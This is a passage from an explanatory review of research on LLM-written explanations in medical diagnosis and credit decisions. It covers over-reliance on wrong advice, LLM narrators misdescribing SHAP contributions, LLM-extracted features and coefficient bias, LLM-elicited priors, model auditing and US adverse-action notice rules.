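Written explanations still helped on average, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. The average gain was (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7. If the gain and the fall stayed the same size, the benefit would disappear for a model that was right only 61% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting." People who copied the model would have scored 83%, while participants averaged 76% with its help.

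Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, and even low-rated ones were persuasive. When the model was right, people were 11.7 points more accurate with low-rated written explanations than with low-rated heat maps. In one case, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the mistake by citing a mismatch between the two halves of the mole.

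In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the three most likely diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without advice, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by 25.8 percentage points when they saw just the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation, although the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

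Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted it. But their accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it couldn't fall far. It also wouldn't change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence of resistance, because the students did the same task and relied on the model more.

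Written explanations also seem to have helped physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and it improved even when the model was wrong. Lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well when they were given written explanations of wrong predictions.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

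Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each from a short description and a scan. One group had no help from an LLM. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a brief standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

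| Format | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no support | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the lower is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the higher is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. The step-by-step format produced no wrong diagnoses with correct explanations.

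The gain of 12.2 points includes the benefit of getting any advice. The gap between the step-by-step group and the standard group is a better measure of what the steps added. It was 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. The standard answers also contained some reasons. In the published example, GPT-4 mentions the main scan findings before it gives a diagnosis. So the study mostly compares long explanations (about 190 words) with short ones (about 60).

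The advice was also more accurate in the step-by-step condition, with 16 right diagnoses out of 20 instead of 15. A single case can change a group's average by up to 5 points, if everyone gets it wrong with one format and right with the other. The extra right diagnosis could therefore account for much of the 7.2 points, even if the explanations had no effect.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and found that the odds of a radiologist being right were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with standard answers (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). But among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the advantage was no longer significant. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the steps, 89.6% with standard answers and 95.8% with the list. The researchers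 point out that this comparison drops cases where the support made more difference. The steps may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

They suggest that the steps helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong advice less often with the steps than with the list of five diagnoses, but about as often as with a standard answer. They also didn't seem to mind errors in the steps. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to GPT-4's explanation.

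### Expertise, checkable reasons and answering first

Neither study clearly showed that written reasons helped people reject wrong advice better than a bare prediction or a brief answer did. The studies differ more in how much harm the reasons caused, probably largely because their readers differed in expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence.

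Expertise doesn't explain why written reasons were the most helpful format for radiologists but the least helpful for primary care physicians. The two results may not conflict, though, because the estimate for primary care physicians is imprecise. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation could have made them anywhere from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so a benefit of a few points would be compatible with both studies.

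It also matters whether a reader can check the reasons against the case. One of the radiologists' patients was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in her right eye socket, and GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. Its reasons were the mass, growths in her liver and her years of blindness in that eye. A radiologist can confirm that these findings are in the record and knows whether they point to melanoma. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided, but probably doesn't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

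When an LLM explains a prediction it made from a table of features, anyone can check the facts it cites against the table. But an LLM can copy facts correctly whether its prediction is right or wrong, so a match is very weak evidence that the prediction is right.

People may also resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer first and showed others the model's advice first, then counted the people who were right only when the model was right. Seeing the advice first raised the share of such people by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw written explanations. The physician result is weak evidence because the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with only about 19 in each. The order made no significant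 difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research with a contrasting result, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Both results make sense if people who haven't yet made up their minds are easier to help and to mislead. Whether to show suggestions first would then depend on how often the model is right.

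### The same predictions with charts or prose

No published experiment seems to have shown one group a regression's coefficients and another an LLM's reasons for the same predictions, then measured how often each group followed the wrong predictions. A few studies make related comparisons, mostly with SHAP. Seeing the coefficients wouldn't necessarily keep people from following a wrong prediction. In one experiment, participants who could see how a linear model priced apartments were worse at correcting its obvious mistake than those who couldn't.

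In the closest study, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people assessed ten loan applications. They gave their own answer, saw a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. Another could explore a dashboard with SHAP charts and four other kinds of explanation, and a third could question a GPT-4 assistant that used the same methods and described the results in prose.

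| | Prediction only | Dashboard | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's right answer when their own was wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Average time for the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 62 minutes |

The dashboard increased over-reliance (following a model's advice when it is wrong), and the LLM assistant increased it further. Unlike the written explanations in the skin study, the assistant didn't make up for this by helping more than the charts when the AI was right. People who used the assistant were also worse at identifying which features mattered most to the model. However, the AI was wrong about only three applications, so each person had few chances to keep a right answer against its advice. He and colleagues also added the LLM group after registering their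 study plans, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Two other groups used a chat interface with fixed questions instead of an LLM, and kept their right answers 23% and 26% of the time. Both rates are close to the dashboard's 29%, so the chat format alone probably doesn't explain the LLM assistant's result.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM that explains its own predictions from structured records. GPT-4o predicted whether people had high incomes and whether students would pass a course, and was right roughly 70% of the time. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

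The explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. Participants followed the predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The explanations meant to be most persuasive didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, which should have helped them notice that the explanations were unreliable.

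Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether the content of an explanation matters. They used a tree-based model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn the model's SHAP values into prose. The same two LLMs then stood in for human readers and estimated the size of each forecast's error. In some trials, they saw an explanation written for a different week, which could not be evidence about the forecast they were judging.

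| What the LLM judges saw | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values and other data | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus the right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| The same, plus an explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right explanation raised the LLM judges' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. The mismatched one raised confidence by nearly as much, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In another test, the researchers altered past electricity readings to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. People may respond differently from LLMs, so these results are mainly a reason to repeat the experiment with human readers.

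Prose does better when researchers measure understanding or appeal. According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues (2025) found that 93% of general users thought LLM-written stories were more convincing than SHAP results alone. The stories also improved people's understanding of the model, but didn't change how often they agreed with it. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a preliminary study, clarity ratings rose from 1.55 for SHAP alone to 3.28 with LLM text tailored to the context. Readers with medical expertise could already interpret the charts and preferred shorter explanations.

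*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested members of the public and medical students and found that an explanation's format often mattered more than its content. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or with the result alone. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if clinicians accept more correct advice without accepting much more wrong advice.

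*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews research on explanations for clinicians. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only six studies measured safety: two found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

### Measures against over-reliance

Zewe suggests that systems should make users give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This may help, but it isn't enough. Everyone in the loan study answered first, yet people with the LLM assistant still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. He et al. also tried prompting people to compare the features they had relied on with those the model used. These people kept their right answers 26% of the time, no more often than people with the dashboard. Other designs that force people to think before accepting advice have worked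 better, including one that Buçinca et al. tested in 2021.

The radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed wrong advice far more often than the other groups, even though a list of alternatives seems like a good way to keep doctors open-minded. Such a list resembles Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal that an LLM should set out the evidence for each possible diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. GPT-4 had also ranked the diagnoses by likelihood. An unranked list, or one that leaves room for the doctor's own suggestion, might work better.

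For the public, Xu and colleagues recommend showing the model's uncertainty in each case, or showing similar photographs instead of a written explanation. Their results give only limited support for the photographs. When the model was wrong, photographs reduced accuracy by 17.0 points, compared with 21.1 for written explanations and 14.6 for a prediction alone. For physicians, the prediction and its confidence were at least as helpful as anything longer, so a system could show those first and give reasons on request.

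There is more evidence for reminders and measures of uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which permanent disclaimers tended to help people rely on an LLM more appropriately, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. They also cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a prediction was. Lukassen and colleagues propose a separate warning for unusual inputs, which readers would see before the explanation. Ordinary software could produce it by comparing a record with the training data, so the warning wouldn't depend on the LLM.

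Xu and colleagues also suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI changes someone's answer substantially. This would be most useful for the people who defer to the model most. In the skin study, lay people who were never right when the model was wrong had scored 65.8% without advice, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. They had the most to gain from good advice but were the least able to tell when the model was wrong.

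An organisation can test whether its staff should treat an LLM's explanations as evidence. It would collect past cases with known outcomes, have the LLM predict and explain them, and ask staff who don't know the outcomes which explanations they find convincing. The likelihood ratio is the share of right predictions with convincing explanations divided by the share of wrong predictions with convincing explanations. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 500 cases would include 100 wrong predictions, enough to estimate the share of wrong predictions that sound convincing to within about 10 percentage points.

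## Combining language models with regression

An LLM's reasons are hard to check mainly because the LLM also makes the prediction. If a regression makes the prediction instead, anyone can compare the LLM's explanation with the coefficients. Researchers have combined the two kinds of model in several ways, each with a different role for the LLM.

| The LLM's job | What it receives | What it produces | What people can inspect | What stays hidden |
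|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | A prediction and each feature's contribution | An explanation in prose | The whole prediction | Why the LLM chose its words |
| Reader | Free text, such as a doctor's note | Features or scores for an additive model | How the model combines them | How the LLM got them from the text |
| Adviser | Names and descriptions of features | Expected coefficients, or a guess at which features matter | The LLM's suggestions and the final coefficients | What the suggestions are based on |
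| Auditor | Access to a model's predictions | A formula for the model and a list of possible faults | Whether each claim is true of the model | How the LLM chose what to test |

### Putting contributions into words

A narrator explains the prediction after it is final, so it can affect how people understand the risk but can't change it. For the man with the flat ST segment, a program would give the LLM the regression's 38% risk and its contributions: +1.3 for the ST segment, +1.2 for being male, −1.0 for the type of pain, and so on. The LLM that diagnosed him on its own played down the ST segment. If a narrator did the same, it would misdescribe the regression, in which the ST segment adds more than any other feature, and anyone with the table could see the mistake.

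In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an LLM depends on being given the contributions. They fitted a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to consumer loans with 24 features, then asked three LLMs to rank the features by importance for each of 500 loans. When the prompt included the regression's ranking, all 1,500 answers reproduced it exactly. For XGBoost, one of the 1,500 answers contained an error, with two months written instead of two years in a feature name.

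The LLMs did much worse when they had only the loan's details, its outcome and the predicted probability. The table shows how many of the regression's top four features they named.

| LLM | Ranking supplied | No ranking | No ranking, but two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 6.7% | 18.2% |

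Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 16.7% on average, so two of the LLMs did worse than chance. The reference ranking may be part of the problem, because Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. A feature with values far from zero can therefore rank high for nearly every borrower, even if it hardly distinguishes them. Still, an LLM can't work out which features drove a regression's prediction from the prediction alone.

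The perfect score is also limited evidence, because the LLMs only had to copy a list, without writing prose or saying whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examined an LLM that had to do both. The predictions came from a combination of tree-based models and a neural network, and phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote the explanations. Its prompt listed the largest feature contributions with their signs.

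The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The predicted risk of default was 94%. Phi-2's explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although all three had lowered the predicted risk. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had raised the predicted risk about three times as much as any other factor.

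Pratama and Tseng think phi-2 fell back on general ideas about credit, such as the idea that ventures are risky. They also blame unstable contributions, citing the fact that income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. But a plain regression could show the same pattern, because SHAP compares each applicant with a typical one, and many applicants earn more than that while many earn less.

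One case can't show how often such mistakes happen, but other LLMs also misdescribe the contributions they are given. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs explain unfavourable predictions about 400 people in credit, employment and education. Some of the explanations contained plausible but false statements, even though the prompt included SHAP values for the three most important features. Certain feature values triggered these statements, and some social groups had those values more often, so the explanations for those groups were less accurate. Using a more faithful LLM removed this difference.

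When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex or race, the LLM narrators also explained less to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. The prediction models hadn't used these attributes, so the difference came from the narrators. Leaving the attributes out of the prompt mostly removed the difference.

Software can catch many of these mistakes before anyone reads the text. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the explanation names only features from the prompt, states the direction of each feature's effect correctly and mentions the largest contribution. If the explanation fails, the system would use a fixed template instead. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), an LLM extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished text. The system then compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections.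 These checks don't cover claims that go beyond the table, such as an invented reason why a feature matters.

A language model can also be asked for advice. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive-care admissions, with suggested tests and treatments. They compared reports based only on the patient's measurements with reports that also used XGBoost's predicted risk of death and its SHAP values. Adding the XGBoost output raised the average quality score, out of 100, from 68.4 to 69.8 with a simple prompt, from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed one, and from 88.6 to 89.8 with a five-turn conversation. The choice of prompt therefore affected quality much more than the XGBoost output.

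Another LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the scores. Its ratings had closely matched clinicians' ratings of earlier reports, but they measured the quality of the clinical information, not whether it agreed with the SHAP values.

People can still over-rely on a language model that describes results accurately. In the loan experiment with a GPT-4 assistant, people abandoned more of their correct answers when the assistant described SHAP results than when they saw charts.

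### Turning text into features

An LLM can also turn thousands of doctors' notes into features or scores, which an additive model then combines.

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, divided hospital admission notes into eight sections, such as medical history and physical examination. An LLM reads each section separately and gives it a score. The model then averages the scores and adds a starting value:

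score = b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8

The score converts to a probability that the patient will die in hospital. Training on past patients adjusts the LLM so that its scores predict deaths. Each section's contribution is exact, because the LLM scores it without access to the others and the prediction is the sum of the section scores.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. With Qwen3-8B, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 when the same LLM read the whole note at once. When the input was instead 50 short questions and answers that a different LLM had extracted from the note, the AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.857 respectively. K and colleagues also tried adding terms for pairs of sections. The best version with pairs scored 0.504 on a measure that focuses on the patients who died, compared with 0.496 for the plain additive model and 0.532 for the unrestricted LLM.

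A doctor can't see how the LLM turns a section into a number. The score shows how much the patient's present illness raised it, but not which sentence was responsible. The short answers narrow this down, and they exposed a flaw in the model, which gave different scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)". Both mean that the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. Anyone can find such a flaw by comparing the scores of similar answers, but K and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no way to correct it. Allergies were also among the most influential of the eight sections, which a doctor would probably want to investigate before using the model.

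In *IDEA*, an LLM both chooses the features and fills in their values. For a loan decision, it might list yes-or-no factors such as stable employment and a good credit history. The LLM then rates up to 256 combinations of these factors from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers fit a logistic regression with pairwise interactions to its ratings. For each real application, the LLM fills in the factors and the regression calculates the probability. As in a surrogate regression, the coefficients describe the LLM's ratings. But here the regression also makes the prediction, so its coefficients are the ones used to calculate the probability.

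Those opinions may not be good. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers, IDEA was right 68.9% of the time. Seventy percent of the borrowers are good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The random forest that Van den Bulck and colleagues fitted to the dataset's actual ratings reached 76% accuracy.

The researchers also replaced IDEA's logistic regression with a small neural network. The network was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate on three datasets, but none of the gains was statistically significant. When there are only a few yes-or-no factors, there seems to be little reason to give up the regression's coefficients. But both models were learning to imitate an LLM's judgements, so the comparison provides little evidence about predicting real outcomes from richer data. Removing the regression's interaction terms lowered average accuracy by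 7.6 points with the largest LLM.

IDEA's clearest advantage is that people can edit it. Setting all of a factor's coefficients to zero stops that factor from affecting the result, whereas telling an LLM to ignore a factor removed only 6–43% of its effect. Experts' edits to the regression corrected 38% of 100 wrong predictions, compared with 12% when they gave an LLM similar feedback in words. But the experts worked only on wrong predictions, so the test doesn't show how many correct predictions their edits would have made wrong.

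An LLM has fewer chances to make mistakes when doctors decide what it should look for. In one approach from *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), an LLM reads notes about prostate cancer and extracts features that clinicians defined. Ordinary code calculates any values that depend on others, and a logistic regression makes the prediction. A doctor can check each extracted value against the note. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM instead writes its own list of yes-or-no features and revises it over several rounds, and a logistic regression then assigns each feature a weight.

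### How reading errors change a coefficient

Human reviewers found that the larger of two LLMs filled in IDEA's factors correctly 86.3% of the time and the smaller one 79.1%. A regression's coefficients apply to whatever the LLM recorded, including its mistakes.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get chest pain on exercise, and heart disease is three times as common among them as among the rest. An LLM reads the patients' notes to identify who gets this pain, and it misclassifies 20% of each group.

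| | Patients | With heart disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the symptom | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Doesn't have it | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| LLM records the symptom | 500 | 260 | 52% |
| LLM records no symptom | 500 | 140 | 28% |

With the correct values, the odds are 300/200 for patients with the symptom and 100/400 for the others. The odds ratio is 6, so the coefficient is ln 6, or 1.79. With the LLM's values, the odds are 260/240 and 140/360, which gives an odds ratio of 2.79 and a coefficient of 1.02. The LLM put 100 patients from each group into the other, so the groups look more alike than they are.

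The same error rate shrinks the coefficient more when the feature is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had the symptom, the coefficient would fall to 0.58, because most of the patients recorded as having the symptom wouldn't have it. Adding more patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, since the new records would contain the same share of errors.

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives a formula for measurements with random errors. In a linear regression with one feature, the errors multiply the coefficient by

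variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the errors vary as much as the true values, the coefficient halves. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) calculates that it shrinks by about 10% if the errors' standard deviation is a third of the true values'. Other coefficients can change too. If chest pain on exercise is more common in older patients, the coefficient for age will include some of the effect missing from the symptom's coefficient.

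Errors can also make a coefficient too large. If the LLM reads every note correctly except those of 40 patients with heart disease, whom it wrongly records as having the symptom, the coefficient rises from 1.79 to 2.43. The LLM might make this error if the notes mention a later diagnosis and it assumes that the patients had typical symptoms. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, states more generally that the bias depends on how the LLM's errors relate to the other variables in the regression.

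The shrunken coefficient of 1.02 understates how strongly the symptom is linked to heart disease, but it is the right one for prediction. Patients whom the LLM records as having the symptom do have a 52% risk. That holds only while the LLM keeps making the same kinds of errors. If the hospital switched to an LLM that read every note correctly, the regression would still predict 52% and 28%, although the true risks would be 60% and 20%. The hospital would need to refit the regression whenever it changed the LLM, even if the new one was better.

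Statisticians can correct for some of these errors. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that treating AI-generated variables as ordinary data biases the estimates and invalidates the usual confidence intervals. It proposes correcting the bias directly or estimating the variables and the regression together. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes splitting the observations behind each feature into separate samples, which works only if the samples' errors are independent. Asking the same LLM to read a note twice may not produce independent errors, because it can make the same mistake both times.

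Researchers can also test how sensitive their regression results are to noise in LLM ratings. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) analyses interview answers that LLMs had rated. It adds noise to the ratings, measures how the coefficients change, and extrapolates back to estimate what they would be with no noise. The most important predictor stayed the same, but some others were no longer statistically significant.

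### Supplying prior beliefs

An LLM can also help to fit a regression without reading any patient's record. When there are few patients, their data determine the coefficients only roughly, and an LLM's general knowledge might improve them. In a Bayesian regression, the analyst starts with a *prior*, which is an expected value for each coefficient and a measure of its uncertainty. Fitting then combines the prior with the data. For a single coefficient, the result is approximately

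(prior value / u² + estimate from data / s²) / (1 / u² + 1 / s²)

where u is the uncertainty of the prior and s is the uncertainty of the estimate. If an LLM expects a coefficient of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a small dataset gives 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.4, the result is 0.42. With 16 times as much data, s falls to 0.1 and the result is 0.18. The LLM's influence therefore fades as the data accumulate.

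*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compares priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the best priors that need no LLM. With 20 training examples, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% on New York housing data that were too recent for the LLM to have memorised. The gains were marginal on two other benchmarks, and on Californian house prices the LLMs' priors increased the average error, mainly because of a few extreme cases. Across 18 further problems, an LLM's expected values helped on six and hurt on four.

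The results were mixed partly because the LLMs tended to report each feature's effect on its own, whereas a coefficient describes the effect with the other features held fixed. In the earlier example of obesity and blood pressure, an LLM might give obesity's full effect of 0.5 when the coefficient should be 0.3.

Averaging 20 LLM answers was no more accurate than using a single one, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. An analyst who treated the answers as 20 independent opinions would be far too confident in them. The LLMs' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Zou and Liu got better results by using the data to set the weight given to the LLM's values, which reduced the harm from a wrong value to about a quarter of what it was with a standard weak prior.

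When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude always gave an expected value of zero. As in the experiments with very small groups of patients, the benefit came from knowing what the features meant.

An LLM can also suggest which features belong in the model, much as TabPFN can suggest interactions. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) found that asking an LLM for the probability that each feature matters worked worse than methods without an LLM. Such probabilities require the LLM to estimate how many features matter as well as which ones. The proposed method uses only the LLM's relative weights and adjusts separately for how many features to include. In *Bayesian Priors From Large Language Models Make Clinical Prediction Models More Interpretable*, Kothari, Feng and colleagues had an LLM score the clinical relevance of features in hospital records, which can contain thousands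 of features. They report that the resulting readmission models predicted well and used features that were far easier to interpret.

The final model is still an ordinary table of coefficients, but the table doesn't show how much of each coefficient came from the patient data and how much from the LLM. This can make errors harder for experts to notice. If someone swaps the codes for "yes" and "no" for a variable in a small dataset, its coefficient may have the wrong sign, which would alert a doctor. A confident prior from the LLM could push the coefficient back to the expected sign and hide the mistake. Analysts can guard against this by also fitting the model without the LLM's values and publishing both sets of coefficients.

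### Auditing a finished model

An LLM auditor sends invented patient records to an existing model, studies the predictions and reports what the model seems to do. It makes no predictions about patients itself. Researchers use surrogate regressions to describe LLMs in a similar way, but here the LLM writes the formula, which describes another model.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) built eight models from the records of a large stroke trial. For each of two outcomes, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra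 audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told that some had planted flaws.

Its formulas reproduced the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive formula fitted by an analyst. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's. A doctor would struggle to take in a formula that long, so such formulas are more useful for testing a model than for explaining it.

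GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. The three failures all involved the same logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That was the smallest of the reversals. Most of the flaws were large, so the test doesn't show how well an LLM would find subtle ones.

The LLM also reported many problems that were minor or absent. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the researchers' test, which generally required an effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, usually a jump in a tree-based model, where predictions naturally move in steps. About 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the program couldn't find in the model.

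A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the test. They knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, so the comparison with the LLM isn't fair, although the LLM's prompt also named the three kinds. An LLM would be most useful for finding a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of, which the experiment didn't test.

Nobody can see how the LLM decided what to test. This matters less when the LLM audits a model than when it makes predictions itself, because each problem it reports is a claim about the audited model that a program can verify. An organisation could have software check every report before a person reads it, but these checks can't show that the LLM found every problem.

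Liu and Yang also asked the LLM for relationships that doctors wouldn't expect, in case the models had learned something new about strokes. Of the 601 it found in the models without planted flaws, 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. After they removed the relationships that the training data didn't support, the figure rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% for relationships found by an ordinary regression scan. The LLM had described the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise the models had learned from their training data.

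## What the law requires when a decision must be explained

A lender that refuses an application in the United States has to give the applicant specific reasons. In the European Union, it may have to explain how an automated system reached the result. Using an LLM instead of a regression does not remove either duty.

### American refusal notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles people to the reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, the lender has 30 days after an application is complete to tell the applicant its decision. The reasons must be specific, so a notice that cites only the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

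The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. American law therefore requires accuracy but very little explanation in the everyday sense, and a lender gains no legal advantage by writing a fluent paragraph instead of four short phrases.

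### From points to reasons

Lenders have traditionally met this duty with a *scorecard*, a table of points for each fact about the applicant. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. A scorecard is often a logistic regression with its coefficients converted to points. If the analyst wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment, she multiplies every coefficient by 20/ln 2, or about 28.9, so a coefficient of 1.39 becomes 40 points.

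Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 160. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for rejecting her. The lender can compare her points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
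|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 52 | 7 | 70 | 25 |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 45 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 39 | 19 |
| Recent credit applications | 22 | 32 | 10 | 34 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 24 | −6 | 26 | −4 |
| Length of residence | 18 | 14 | −4 | 15 | −3 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 232 | 72 |

If the lender gives three reasons, the first method gives debt, length of credit history and recent applications, while the second gives payment history, debt and length of credit history. The first list omits payment history because people who only just pass tend to have blemished records too, so hers doesn't stand out among them. The CFPB accepts both methods. Even when every point is visible, the "principal" reasons therefore depend on the comparison group. The second method uses the same subtraction as SHAP does for an additive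 model.

Under all of the methods, her job and her residence can't be reasons for the decision against her, because both earned more points than average. A notice that cited either would be false. The LLM narrator made the same mistake when it cited a borrower's income, which had lowered the predicted risk.

### What an LLM's reasons would have to pass

An LLM that makes the decision itself produces no points to compare. The commentary has one set of rules for scoring systems and another for human judgement, where the reasons must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. An LLM is not clearly either one, but both sets of rules require accurate reasons.

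Before using an LLM's written reasons in a notice, a lender would need evidence that the stated factors counted against the applicant and that no principal factor is missing. It could get some by imitating the first scorecard method, replacing one factor in the refused application with a typical value from applicants who only just passed and running the LLM many times. Suppose the LLM approves the original application in 5 runs out of 100, but approves it in 60 with the debt changed, 30 with a longer credit history, and 8 with a better payment history. If the LLM's explanation cites payment history, it has named a minor factor, and if it doesn't mention debt, it has left out the main one. The lender would also have to change factors in pairs, since two of them might matter only together.

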